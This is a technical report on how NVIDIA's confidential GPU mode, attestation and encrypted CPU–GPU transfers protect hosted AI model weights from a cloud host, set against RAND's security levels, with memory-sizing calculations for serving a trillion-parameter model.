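# Confidential GPU computing as protection for hosted model weights against the cloud host

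## How a cloud host can read hosted weights, and who must be kept out

Confidential GPU computing is a set of hardware features that keep a computer's operator from reading the programs and data a customer runs on its graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA builds these features into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as a mode that can be switched on or off, and cloud companies rent out machines that run in this mode. A hospital can use such a machine to keep patient records private from the cloud company, and an AI company can do the same for its model.

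The AI company has to hide the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, explains that a copy is so valuable because a thief who has it needs no training data and no training run. The thief does need the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

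AI companies often serve their models from data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In this report, the host is the company that owns and runs the machines, together with its staff and management software, and the model provider is the company that owns the weights. A provider may have several hosts, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did by November 2025, when it had partnerships with all three cloud companies. The blogger elsiejang1 concluded from this, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or site used to serve them.

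### The path of a weight file

Suppose a model provider rents an ordinary GPU server to run a one-terabyte model, a size that some frontier models had reached by 2024, according to RAND. The weights file starts in the host's storage service, which by default encrypts files under keys that the host manages, so the host can decrypt them. If the provider encrypts the file before uploading it and keeps the key elsewhere, the host holds only ciphertext and cannot read the weights while they stay in storage.

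The model provider rents a virtual machine from the cloud host, which is a slice of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer. The host installs and controls the hypervisor, the program that divides the server into these slices and gives each its share of memory, disk and devices. Serving software often keeps a copy of the weights on the virtual machine's local disk so that it can restart quickly, and the host can copy that disk through the hypervisor. Encrypting the disk from inside the virtual machine helps only in part, because the key is then in the virtual machine's memory, which the hypervisor also manages.

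The weights usually first appear unencrypted in CPU memory, when the serving software decrypts them. The hypervisor maintains the tables that map each virtual machine's memory to physical memory, and on an ordinary server it can read any page without leaving a trace inside the virtual machine. It can also save a virtual machine's entire memory to a file, which is a standard management function.

From there the weights cross the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, again unencrypted. The hypervisor controls which devices and software can access the memory at either end, and a person with the right equipment can record the traffic on the link. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the model serves requests, possibly weeks. The CPU can address GPU memory across the same link, so privileged host software can reach the weights there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference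 Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security firm and a model provider, also lists the accelerator's own debugging features, including memory dumps, as a way to read the weights.

Crash dumps are an easily overlooked way for a host to obtain parts of a model. When an operating system or driver fails, it may write the contents of memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault. If the machine was serving a model, the dump can contain pieces of it. The host can also trigger a dump deliberately. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists memory inspection, disk scraping and administrative debugging tools as the privileged actions a protected machine has to withstand. These cover most of the steps involved in taking a model from a dump.

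A model's large size does little to protect its weights from the host. To prevent theft, RAND suggests, among other measures, limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 400 kilobytes an hour, for example, about 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year, or a third of one per cent of a one-terabyte model. This works if the defender controls the network, but a cloud host owns the network. Over an ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre connection, it could transfer a terabyte in about 80 seconds.

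### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Providers already encrypt weights at rest (on disk) and in transit (over the network), and RAND expects both even at a modest level of security. Neither measure protects the weights while they are in use. To answer a request, a GPU multiplies the numbers in the request by the weights, layer after layer, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this requires direct access to the values. Some program therefore has to hold the decryption key and decrypt the weights. On an ordinary cloud machine, that program runs under the host's hypervisor.

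Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would solve this problem if it were fast enough. But according to *OpenPcc* (2026), THOR, a system that runs language models this way on GPUs, produces about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-token answer, or a couple of paragraphs, takes 25 minutes. That is too slow to sell, so practical protection leaves the weights unencrypted while they are in use and controls who can read them.

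### The protected machine in outline

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine and its operator cannot read or alter its contents. Recent server CPUs can extend a TEE to an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory under a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine and allots it processor time, but it can read only ciphertext in the machine's private memory.

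A confidential VM alone would still have to send the weights to an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing* (antdl, 2023), written for Microsoft when the mode arrived with the H100 chip, describes how the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and uses hardware firewalls to block access by the CPU and other GPUs. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the CPU's TEE encrypts the weights before they cross PCIe, and they become readable again only on the GPU's side. The weights are therefore readable inside both the confidential VM and the protected GPU memory, so both must be secure.

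The provider is remote and cannot see the hardware, so a host could supply an ordinary machine and claim that it is protected. Attestation guards against this. As the hardware starts, it computes hashes of its firmware, its configuration and the software it loads, and signs them with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer placed in the chip. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with known-good values, called reference measurements. If both checks pass, a service called a key broker releases the decryption key for the weights into the confidential VM. Until then, the host has only an encrypted file. NVIDIA notes that this exchange normally happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests.

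### Five adversaries inside one company

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* claims that even administrators with full system privileges cannot reach the data or models inside the protected environment. That claim covers one kind of person with one kind of access, but a host is a large organisation, and at least five different adversaries can act from within it.

The most ordinary attacker is a single administrator who has been bribed or blackmailed, or who wants the weights himself. He can use his credentials for the host's management systems to copy disks, save memory or attach a debugger, though his colleagues or his employer's logs may expose him. Some hosts remove this access altogether. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System, whose design prevents operator access and which a third party has reviewed, but they concede that outsiders find such controls hard to verify.

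An intruder who has taken control of the hypervisor can read the memory of every ordinary virtual machine on the server, much as the host's own administrators can, but no one supervises him. He is probably on another continent, so he cannot touch the hardware.

A technician, by contrast, may have no login, but he replaces failed drives and memory modules as part of his job, so nobody wonders why he has a server open. He can remove parts or insert a recording device between a memory module and its socket, and commercial confidential computing was not designed to stop him.

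The hosting company itself could also deliberately set out to read the weights. It can combine everything that the administrator, the intruder and the technician can do, and take its time. It can rewrite its hypervisor, choose which physical server runs a customer's virtual machine, move that server to a laboratory and have a team of engineers work on it for months. If the provider keeps its decryption key in the host's key service, the company runs that service too. The law and the business it would lose if discovered are serious restraints, but the large hosts also develop their own models and so compete with some of the providers they serve.

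A state can compel the cloud host to use its existing access to the weights. Commercial interests then no longer restrain the host, because it has no choice and may have to keep the order secret, and the state can contribute its own money and specialists. In analysing state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign nation that tries to take the weights in secret. It also warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. How far the law allows such an order to the host depends on where the servers are and where the host has its headquarters.

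The five differ in motive, but how well they are protected against depends only on their access. The confidential VM and the GPU's confidential mode are designed to stop the administrator and the intruder, who work through software. Against the company, whether willing or compelled, they close the software routes but leave the physical ones open. On the same rented machine, a provider that fears only rogue staff and hackers therefore gets much stronger protection than one that fears the host's board of directors.

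### RAND's levels, and what has changed since

RAND's 2024 report is the usual standard for judging which attackers must be kept out. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to stop it. The levels are cumulative.

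| Level | Operations it should stop | Measures that bear on a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | An ordinary cloud data centre is good enough |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Encryption at rest and in transit; keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Machines shared with no other organisation; a cloud network reserved for sensitive data |
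| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Confidential computing; at least a separate room; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; strict limits on hardware suppliers |

As the right-hand column shows, using the cloud improves security at SL1 and SL2, because a hyperscaler guards its buildings better than a start-up would. By SL4, however, RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide the recommended isolation, and suggests that a more "boutique" service might.

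RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4. It reports overwhelming agreement among the experts that confidential computing is the next strategic step, although they disagreed about much else at the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing. The TEE must include protection against physical attack, which RAND noted that GPU implementations lacked. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code must decrypt the weights, run the model and output only the model's response. RAND added that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

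The five adversaries do not fit this scale neatly. An administrator or technician acting alone is an insider and so belongs in OC3. An intruder in the hypervisor could belong to almost any class. The scale hardly covers the host as a company, because it measures how well an operation can gain access, which the host already has. RAND treats such a company mainly as a supplier, and advises the provider to check that the supplier's security matches its own. This is sensible advice if the host might be careless, but it is of little use if the host is hostile.

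Later work has mostly been about the most capable attackers on the scale. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft written with help from security staff at AI companies, describe the OC5 opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 people with up to a billion dollars and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They want accelerators that protect the weights from this opponent even if the host system is compromised, the links between chips are intercepted, or the hardware is physically attacked. They find that today's products fall short. Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a TEE in the CPU, whereas they want the accelerator to control its own memory, and commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. They also warn that a hostile host might chain individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks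 the weights. Current products have no mechanism against this, although in Ascend-CC, a research design, the accelerator's firmware checks the order of tasks.

The draft also gives up on public access, which RAND's 2024 report had still hoped to reconcile with security. Its SL5 network has no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts, so it suits a company's internal research but not a public service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a similar direction, with purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. In 2024 RAND called SL5 currently impossible, but it now holds that such centres can be built with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. For a provider that sells access to its model from a hyperscaler's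 data centre, SL4 is therefore the relevant goal, and the first of RAND's three conditions is the one that the host's hardware does not meet.

### Who runs the serving software

Everything so far assumes that the provider rents bare machines and runs its own serving software on them. For many models, the provider instead hands the model to the host, which runs it on its own software and offers it to customers as a service through its own interface. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples of such cloud inference services.

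On rented machines with confidential mode on, the host has to break through that protection to reach the weights. In a service the host runs itself, it already has access, because the serving software must load the weights unencrypted and whoever writes that software can add a line that saves a copy. Running the software inside a TEE does little to prevent this, since the TEE keeps out everyone except the program inside it, and that program belongs to the host. Attestation would only confirm that the host's program is running unaltered. Read literally, RAND's SL3 rules out this arrangement well before confidential computing comes up, since it allows no third-party service to have access to the weights.

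The provider can repair this arrangement by deciding which software may receive the key. Antdl's example is a key broker that releases the model's key only to a TEE running a known public version of an inference server, such as NVIDIA's Triton. The host can then operate the service, but if it changes the program, the hash changes and the broker does not release the key. This check is useful only if the provider knows what the approved program does. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, both the provider and the host must therefore be able to read the source code, and they need assurance that the running binary was built from it. If the host alone builds the binary, the provider cannot rule out that the host added something. A reproducible build provides this assurance because each side compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical.

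Hosts have reasons to dislike this. NVIDIA points out that hosts may distrust providers too, since a provider's code might be malicious or try to break out into the host's systems, and a host that cannot see into a machine has a harder time policing it. Maintenance is also harder, because the provider must approve every update to the serving software before it can load the model. So even on confidential GPUs, whether a host-run service protects the weights from the host depends on who controls the list of approved hashes.

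### Whom the provider still has to trust

Confidential computing reduces the number of parties that could betray the provider, but some remain. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

The protection depends on NVIDIA, which designs the GPU, writes the firmware that enforces the confidential mode and gives each chip the key that signs its attestation reports. NVIDIA also runs a service that many customers use to check those reports. An error in the firmware could expose the protected memory, and a leaked signing key could let a host pass off a fake GPU as genuine. The protection depends just as much on Intel or AMD, which has the same role for the CPU, because the weights pass through the confidential VM unencrypted on their way to the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during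 manufacture can bypass every other protection. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, and a state able to compel the host may have some power over them too.

A model provider can avoid trusting the cloud host only if the host did not make the attestation hardware. Amazon designs its own Nitro System. A provider that relies on Nitro for isolation gains real protection against a rogue Amazon administrator, but it has to trust Amazon's word that it is protected against Amazon itself. The host can also switch the service off at any time, which disrupts service for the provider's customers but does not disclose the weights.

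The provider itself is last on the list. Its serving software, the operating system in the confidential VM and all the libraries they include run alongside the unencrypted weights, and a program with a vulnerability passes attestation as readily as a sound one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise minimizing third-party components and protecting the build system, where an attacker could plant code that would then pass every check. They mention a 2016 conference talk that described developers downloading the build tools for a secure enclave over an unencrypted connection. Confidential mode also does not protect other copies of the weights, such as a careless backup or files left on a training cluster.

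## How the GPU's confidential mode hides weights from the host

The host owns and installs the GPU, updates its firmware, decides which virtual machine gets it, and can reset it at any time. Confidential mode has to hide the weights from the host even though the host keeps nearly all of these powers.

NVIDIA has described the design in white papers and talks, mostly in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They altered NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log their exchanges with the GPU, swapped in modified libraries to watch the closed software from outside, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine was an AMD server with one H100 attached to a confidential VM.

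### Starting the GPU

According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the host itself switches on confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The setting takes effect only when the GPU resets. During the reset, the GPU's firmware erases the GPU's memory and internal state, then sets up the firewall, and only then opens the PCIe link to the CPU. The host can switch the mode off at any time, but this requires another reset, which erases the weights.

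The GPU's attestation report records whether confidential mode is on, because a dishonest host could leave it off and claim otherwise. The report also shows a third setting, "devtools", which developers use to measure performance. Software runs in this setting as it does when the mode is on, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the protections as off. According to the August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in this setting fails attestation.

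Several small processors inside the GPU start during the reset, and the host must not be able to load its own firmware onto any of them. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Permanent code in the GPU checks the FSP's firmware before it runs, and on some servers a separate security chip checks it as well.

The FSP then helps to start the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The GSP's firmware comes with the NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues traced how it gets from there to the GPU:

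1. The driver places the firmware in ordinary shared memory, where the host can alter it.
2. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first part, together with its hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies that first part and verifies NVIDIA's signature before letting it run.
4. The first part copies the much larger remainder into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.

If the host changes the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the GSP does not start. The signature proves only that NVIDIA approved the firmware, not that the firmware is free of errors.

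The last controller is the Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed for confidential mode. An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this because it happens inside the chip. NVIDIA said in its 2023 talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but its patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for security because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary.

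### One secret and 44 keys

Once the GSP is ready, the driver and the GPU need to agree on a secret without revealing it to the host, even though all their messages pass through the host's hardware. They do this with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. Its central step here is a Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

In the textbook form of this exchange, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a random number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*. The GPU picks a random number *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number, which gives both *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*. The host can see the two values sent over the link, but it cannot feasibly compute the result from them if the numbers are large enough.

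The exchange alone would not stop the host from posing as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU. The driver therefore also uses the GPU's certificate to verify that the other party is a genuine GPU.

The two sides use the shared secret to derive all the session keys that protect traffic between them. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on the H100.

| Engine | Main job | Session keys | What the keys protect |
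|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Manages the GPU | 6 | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2 | Verifies commands, decrypts incoming data, wipes memory | 6 | Traffic from applications (2), traffic from drivers (2), wiping commands (2) |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the GPU | 32 | Bulk data |

There are 32 keys because each of the eight logical copy engines has separate keys for the two directions and for two privilege levels, application and driver (8 × 2 × 2). Because the keys differ by direction, the host cannot record a message leaving the GPU and feed it back in as input.

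According to NVIDIA's first white paper on the mode, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware holds the session keys where the hypervisor cannot reach them and destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The GPU allows only one key exchange each time it starts, so if the driver unloads, the GPU must reset before it can be used again, and the provider must reload the whole model. NVIDIA therefore tells customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

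### The firewall around registers and memory

A CPU controls a GPU through address windows on the PCIe link, known as BARs (after the base address registers that define them). BAR0 gives access to the GPU's registers, which hold its settings and status, and other BARs give access to its memory. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change both the registers and the memory.

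In confidential mode, a hardware filter that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the GPU's registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested the filter by running a program on the host that read the whole 16-megabyte BAR0 window four bytes at a time, first with the mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of a read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
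| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Turning the mode on cut the number of fields that returned a value from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, a factor of about 320. This is a better measure of the mode's effect than the 99.78% figure, because about nine reads in ten returned nothing useful even with the mode off.

The host needs a few registers to manage the card, for example to reset it. NVIDIA does not publish what its registers mean, so the contents of most of the 1,042 are unknown, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain them. Nothing in the scan suggests that weights leak through these registers. But the program only read registers, so it does not show which ones the host can still write to, and a writable register could be more dangerous than a readable one.

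The firewall also blocks outside access to the protected GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region. A small part of the GPU's memory stays accessible from outside for encrypted commands and encrypted data moving between GPUs.

The GPU must also keep programs running on it from copying the weights into unprotected memory. The compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, cannot access anything outside protected memory while they work on protected data, and any attempt causes a memory fault. The copy engines can move data out of protected memory, but the hardware encrypts that data.

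Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, from which an observer could infer what the GPU is doing, and JTAG, a hardware debugging port. Servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to administer the machine remotely. According to Nertney, this controller normally gives full access to everything in the server, but in confidential mode it gets only general information about the card's health.

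### The path of one block of weights

After the key broker releases the key, the serving software decrypts one layer of the model in the confidential VM's private memory. The GPU cannot fetch the weights from there because the CPU blocks devices from accessing that memory. NVIDIA's CUDA driver, through which programs use the GPU, therefore encrypts the weights again before sending them. It uses AES-GCM, a standard method that produces a ciphertext and an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute correctly. The driver puts both in the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The host can read and change everything in this buffer because it is ordinary shared memory.

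A copy engine then fetches the ciphertext across PCIe and recomputes the tag. If the host has changed even one bit, the two tags differ and the transfer fails with an error. If they match, the copy engine decrypts the weights into protected GPU memory, where the compute engines can use them. The model's output returns by the same route, encrypted with the key for the opposite direction.

Three keys protect the weights in turn on their way to the GPU: the provider's key encrypts the file, the CPU's key encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the session key encrypts the transfer. The host never receives any of these keys.

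NVIDIA describes this route, but independent evidence for it is incomplete. Gu and colleagues observed the CUDA driver collecting the keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, and calling OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The transfer itself happens in closed software. They call their account of it "reasoned speculation" and list the confidentiality and integrity of this path as unknown. Their observations fit NVIDIA's description but do not establish that every transfer of weights takes the encrypted route. A provider with its own server could check part of this by loading a known pattern of numbers and searching shared memory for it from the hypervisor.

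Commands to the GPU also need protection, because the host might try to send its own, such as one to overwrite part of the model. Gu and colleagues could trace this protection in detail for the open-source driver that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. The driver first sends SEC2 a set of signed commands, and SEC2 verifies the signatures before it sets up 16 launch channels inside protected memory. After that, each new batch of commands arrives encrypted. A fixed routine in the launch channel decrypts the batch into protected memory, and a copy engine executes it from there. However, the researchers found unencrypted bookkeeping data around these commands that can reveal patterns of activity.

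NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer on Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the updated white paper, describes a method in which the hardware encrypts the PCIe link itself and the confidential VM admits the GPU as a trusted device. The GPU can then read the VM's private memory directly, without the extra copy. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this method. Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, Hopper and Blackwell still used only the staging buffer. The Linux kernel gained its first support for the new method in February 2026.

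### Counters against replay

The host can also record an encrypted message and resend it later. The message's tag would still be correct, so checking for alterations would not catch it. A host that replays old messages could put outdated data into the model or make the GPU repeat a command.

Both sides count their messages so that the host can't replay old ones. Besides the key, AES-GCM takes a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV). Each channel has one IV for each direction and increases it after every message. The copy engine decrypts with its own count and ignores any number that comes with the message. Suppose the host records message 41 and inserts it again when the copy engine has reached 57. The engine computes the tag with 57, gets a different tag from the one attached, and rejects the message. The same check catches messages that the host drops or reorders.

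Changing the IV also keeps the data secret. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key *K* and the IV, and combines it with the data *P* to produce the ciphertext *C*:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, IV)

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of *P* flips wherever the stream *S* has a one. If two messages used the same key and IV, their streams would be identical and would cancel out when the ciphertexts were combined, so that *C₁* ⊕ *C₂* = *P₁* ⊕ *P₂*. A host that knew the first message, perhaps because it came from a public file, could then calculate the second and read any weights it contained.

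The system must therefore replace the key before the counter runs out. Nertney puts the limit at 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, which would take longer than the age of the universe to reach at a billion messages a second. Yet the 2025 release notes list exhausted IVs as a known problem that crashes applications in one multi-GPU mode. This suggests that only some of the 96 bits count messages. The AES-GCM standard allows such a split, with the remaining bits identifying the sender. Channels on the same copy engine need some such split anyway, because they share a key and must never use the same IV.

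NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether the software replaces the keys automatically. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in August 2025 that it does, with no exception for Blackwell. The release notes from the same month state that neither Blackwell nor Hopper's multi-GPU mode supports automatic replacement. The release notes are more specific and probably right for that version. NVIDIA warns that without automatic replacement, an attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and advises restarting the confidential VM to get new keys. The weights add little to this risk if they cross the link only once, when the model loads. Most later traffic is commands, prompts and answers.

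### Wiping memory before reuse

If shutting down the confidential VM left the weights in GPU memory, the host could shut it down, attach the GPU to its own machine and read the weights.

When the virtual machine and its driver stop, the GPU locks itself until the next reset, when the firmware erases the memory, registers and session keys. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud specify that the address windows stay blocked until the erasure is finished, whichever mode the GPU is about to enter. Nertney adds that the lock is meant to defeat cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads data that survived in its memory.

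Memory is also reassigned while the GPU is running, as software releases space it no longer needs. The driver therefore sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite the released memory with zeros. SEC2 verifies the signature, wipes large areas piece by piece and reports when each piece is done. The signature prevents the host from altering a command, for instance to erase something else.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

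Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted once they are in the GPU. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes two partner companies as keeping model weights "encrypted throughout active inference". Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory when the GPU processes them.

NVIDIA's own white paper confirms that Gu and colleagues are right about the H100. Nertney writes that the GPU's memory "is not encrypted" and that the compute engines work on unencrypted data there. He explains that the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as the processor, where NVIDIA considers it safe from common tools such as interposers. Leaving it unencrypted also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed.

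It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur omit the sentence about unencrypted memory without replacing it. They do mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this most likely refers loosely to the keys for traffic between the two memories. Nearly the same phrase appears in the 2023 white paper, a few pages before the plain statement that the H100's memory is not encrypted.

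The 2025 release notes cover each product separately. For the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package, NVIDIA states that traffic between the GPU and memory is encrypted. It makes no such statement for the B200, the Blackwell GPU for large AI servers. NVIDIA seems to encrypt memory traffic where an attacker could reach the wires without opening the package. A provider should therefore assume that its weights are unencrypted in the memory of an H100 or a B200, though for the B200 this is inferred only from the lack of a statement.

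Access control protects the weights in the GPU's memory, backed by the difficulty of getting into the GPU package. Encrypting the memory would mainly help against someone who taps the wires. It would do less against a flaw in the firewall, because hardware that decrypts data for legitimate reads would normally also decrypt it for reads the firewall wrongly allowed.

### Attacks that NVIDIA leaves out

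In NVIDIA's threat model, the attacker may control the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the server's boot firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker may also record and alter traffic on the PCIe link, load different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or remove it from the server. NVIDIA aims to protect code and data against all of this. It also aims to withstand what it calls basic physical attacks, such as interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory, but it relies on Intel or AMD to protect the CPU's memory.

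Two kinds of attack are out of scope. The first is denial of service, where the host cuts the power, disconnects the network or refuses to run the virtual machine.

The second exclusion, "sophisticated physical attacks", matters more for weights. Gu and colleagues cite opening the chip package to probe its internal connections or the HBM as an example. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because modern packages have many layers and dense wiring. This would strongly deter a technician with one server and a few minutes, but a hosting company owns thousands of these GPUs and can afford to ruin some for practice. The company would still have to succeed on a chip running the provider's model, since the weights disappear at the next reset.

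### What outsiders cannot inspect

NVIDIA has published the source code for its kernel driver, its attestation tools, and the driver that manages shared memory between CPU and GPU. The rest of the stack is closed, including the firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2, the firewall circuits, the meaning of the registers, and the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver.

NVIDIA has also encrypted its firmware for several generations. According to Nertney, this is meant to keep attackers from easily searching it for vulnerabilities. But the encryption also prevents a provider's own auditors from inspecting the firmware, and a well-funded state may still find a way to read it.

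The closed-source CUDA software is a particular concern because it must read the weights to encrypt them before sending them to the GPU. The provider can restrict this software's network connections because it runs inside the confidential VM, but can't do the same for the firmware, which runs on the GPU's own controllers.

One of RAND's conditions for confidential computing was that only audited and signed code should run inside the protected environment. NVIDIA's firmware is signed, and attestation can confirm which version is running, but a provider cannot audit the firmware without NVIDIA's cooperation. Gu and colleagues examined one type of GPU with particular driver and firmware versions, and NVIDIA has since changed parts of the design. On Blackwell, for instance, SEC2 can start the GSP in place of the FSP, judging by the driver's code.

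## Choosing hardware and cloud machines that can hold the model

Confidential mode protects a model only if all its weights are on GPUs running in that mode. The provider therefore needs enough of these GPUs to hold the whole model, protected links between them, and a host that rents them out. NVIDIA makes servers that meet these conditions for a trillion-parameter model, but the confidential VMs that Microsoft and Google list for sale have only one GPU each.

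### How much memory the model needs

The size of the weights is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 GB. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the provider would need thirteen, more than the eight in NVIDIA's standard server.

The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has more than twice as much memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 183 GB of usable memory on each of the eight B200s in a server. Together they have 1,464 GB, which leaves 464 GB after the weights are loaded. For confidential mode, the driver reserves only 700 MB on each GPU, or 5.6 GB across the server.

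Most of the remaining 464 GB goes to the key-value cache. As the model reads a conversation, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next token. In a common design, the cache for one token takes up this many bytes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A hypothetical but plausible model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and one byte per number would need 163,840 bytes per token. At that size, 464 GB could hold about 2.8 million tokens, or 28 simultaneous conversations of 100,000 tokens. The actual capacity would be somewhat lower because the serving software also needs working memory.

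At two bytes per parameter, the same weights need 2,000 GB, so a provider using B200s has to add a second server. Eight of the newer B300s, with a nominal 288 GB each, have 2,304 GB in total, so they could hold the weights in one server with at most 304 GB left for the cache. Rounding the weights to four bits would shrink them to about 500 GB, which even eight H100s could hold, but such coarse rounding can make the model's answers worse.

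Published tests in confidential mode have used models with fewer than a trillion parameters. The largest model Asad and Grunseid ran was Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters and takes up about 400 GB at one byte per parameter. NVIDIA tested the same model on B300s. The memory calculation also holds for a trillion parameters, but these tests can't show how fast a model of that size would run.

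### Links between GPUs in one server

NVIDIA's first general release of confidential mode, in February 2024, allowed only one GPU per confidential VM (NVIDIA, 2024). One GPU is enough for a small model. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, and the larger model's weights take up only about 60 GB at two bytes per parameter. With a single GPU, the weights move to and from it only over the PCIe link to the CPU.

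Serving software spreads a larger model over several GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results many times for each token. They do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink runs through switch chips called NVSwitches.

NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which lets one confidential VM use several H100s. Gu and colleagues explain that the mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. An attacker who can intercept data on the NVLink links or in the switches may therefore be able to read or change it.

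The weights themselves cross NVLink in readable form if the software loads them onto one GPU and copies them from there to the others. The provider can avoid this by loading each GPU's share directly from the confidential VM. The intermediate results are also sensitive because they carry information about customers' prompts and reveal the inputs and outputs of each group of layers. Those inputs and outputs would give someone trying to reconstruct the weights much more information than the model's final answers.

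An attacker can exploit this gap only by tapping wires inside the server or compromising a switch. The gap matters more if the provider fears the hosting company or its technicians than if it fears an administrator with a stolen password.

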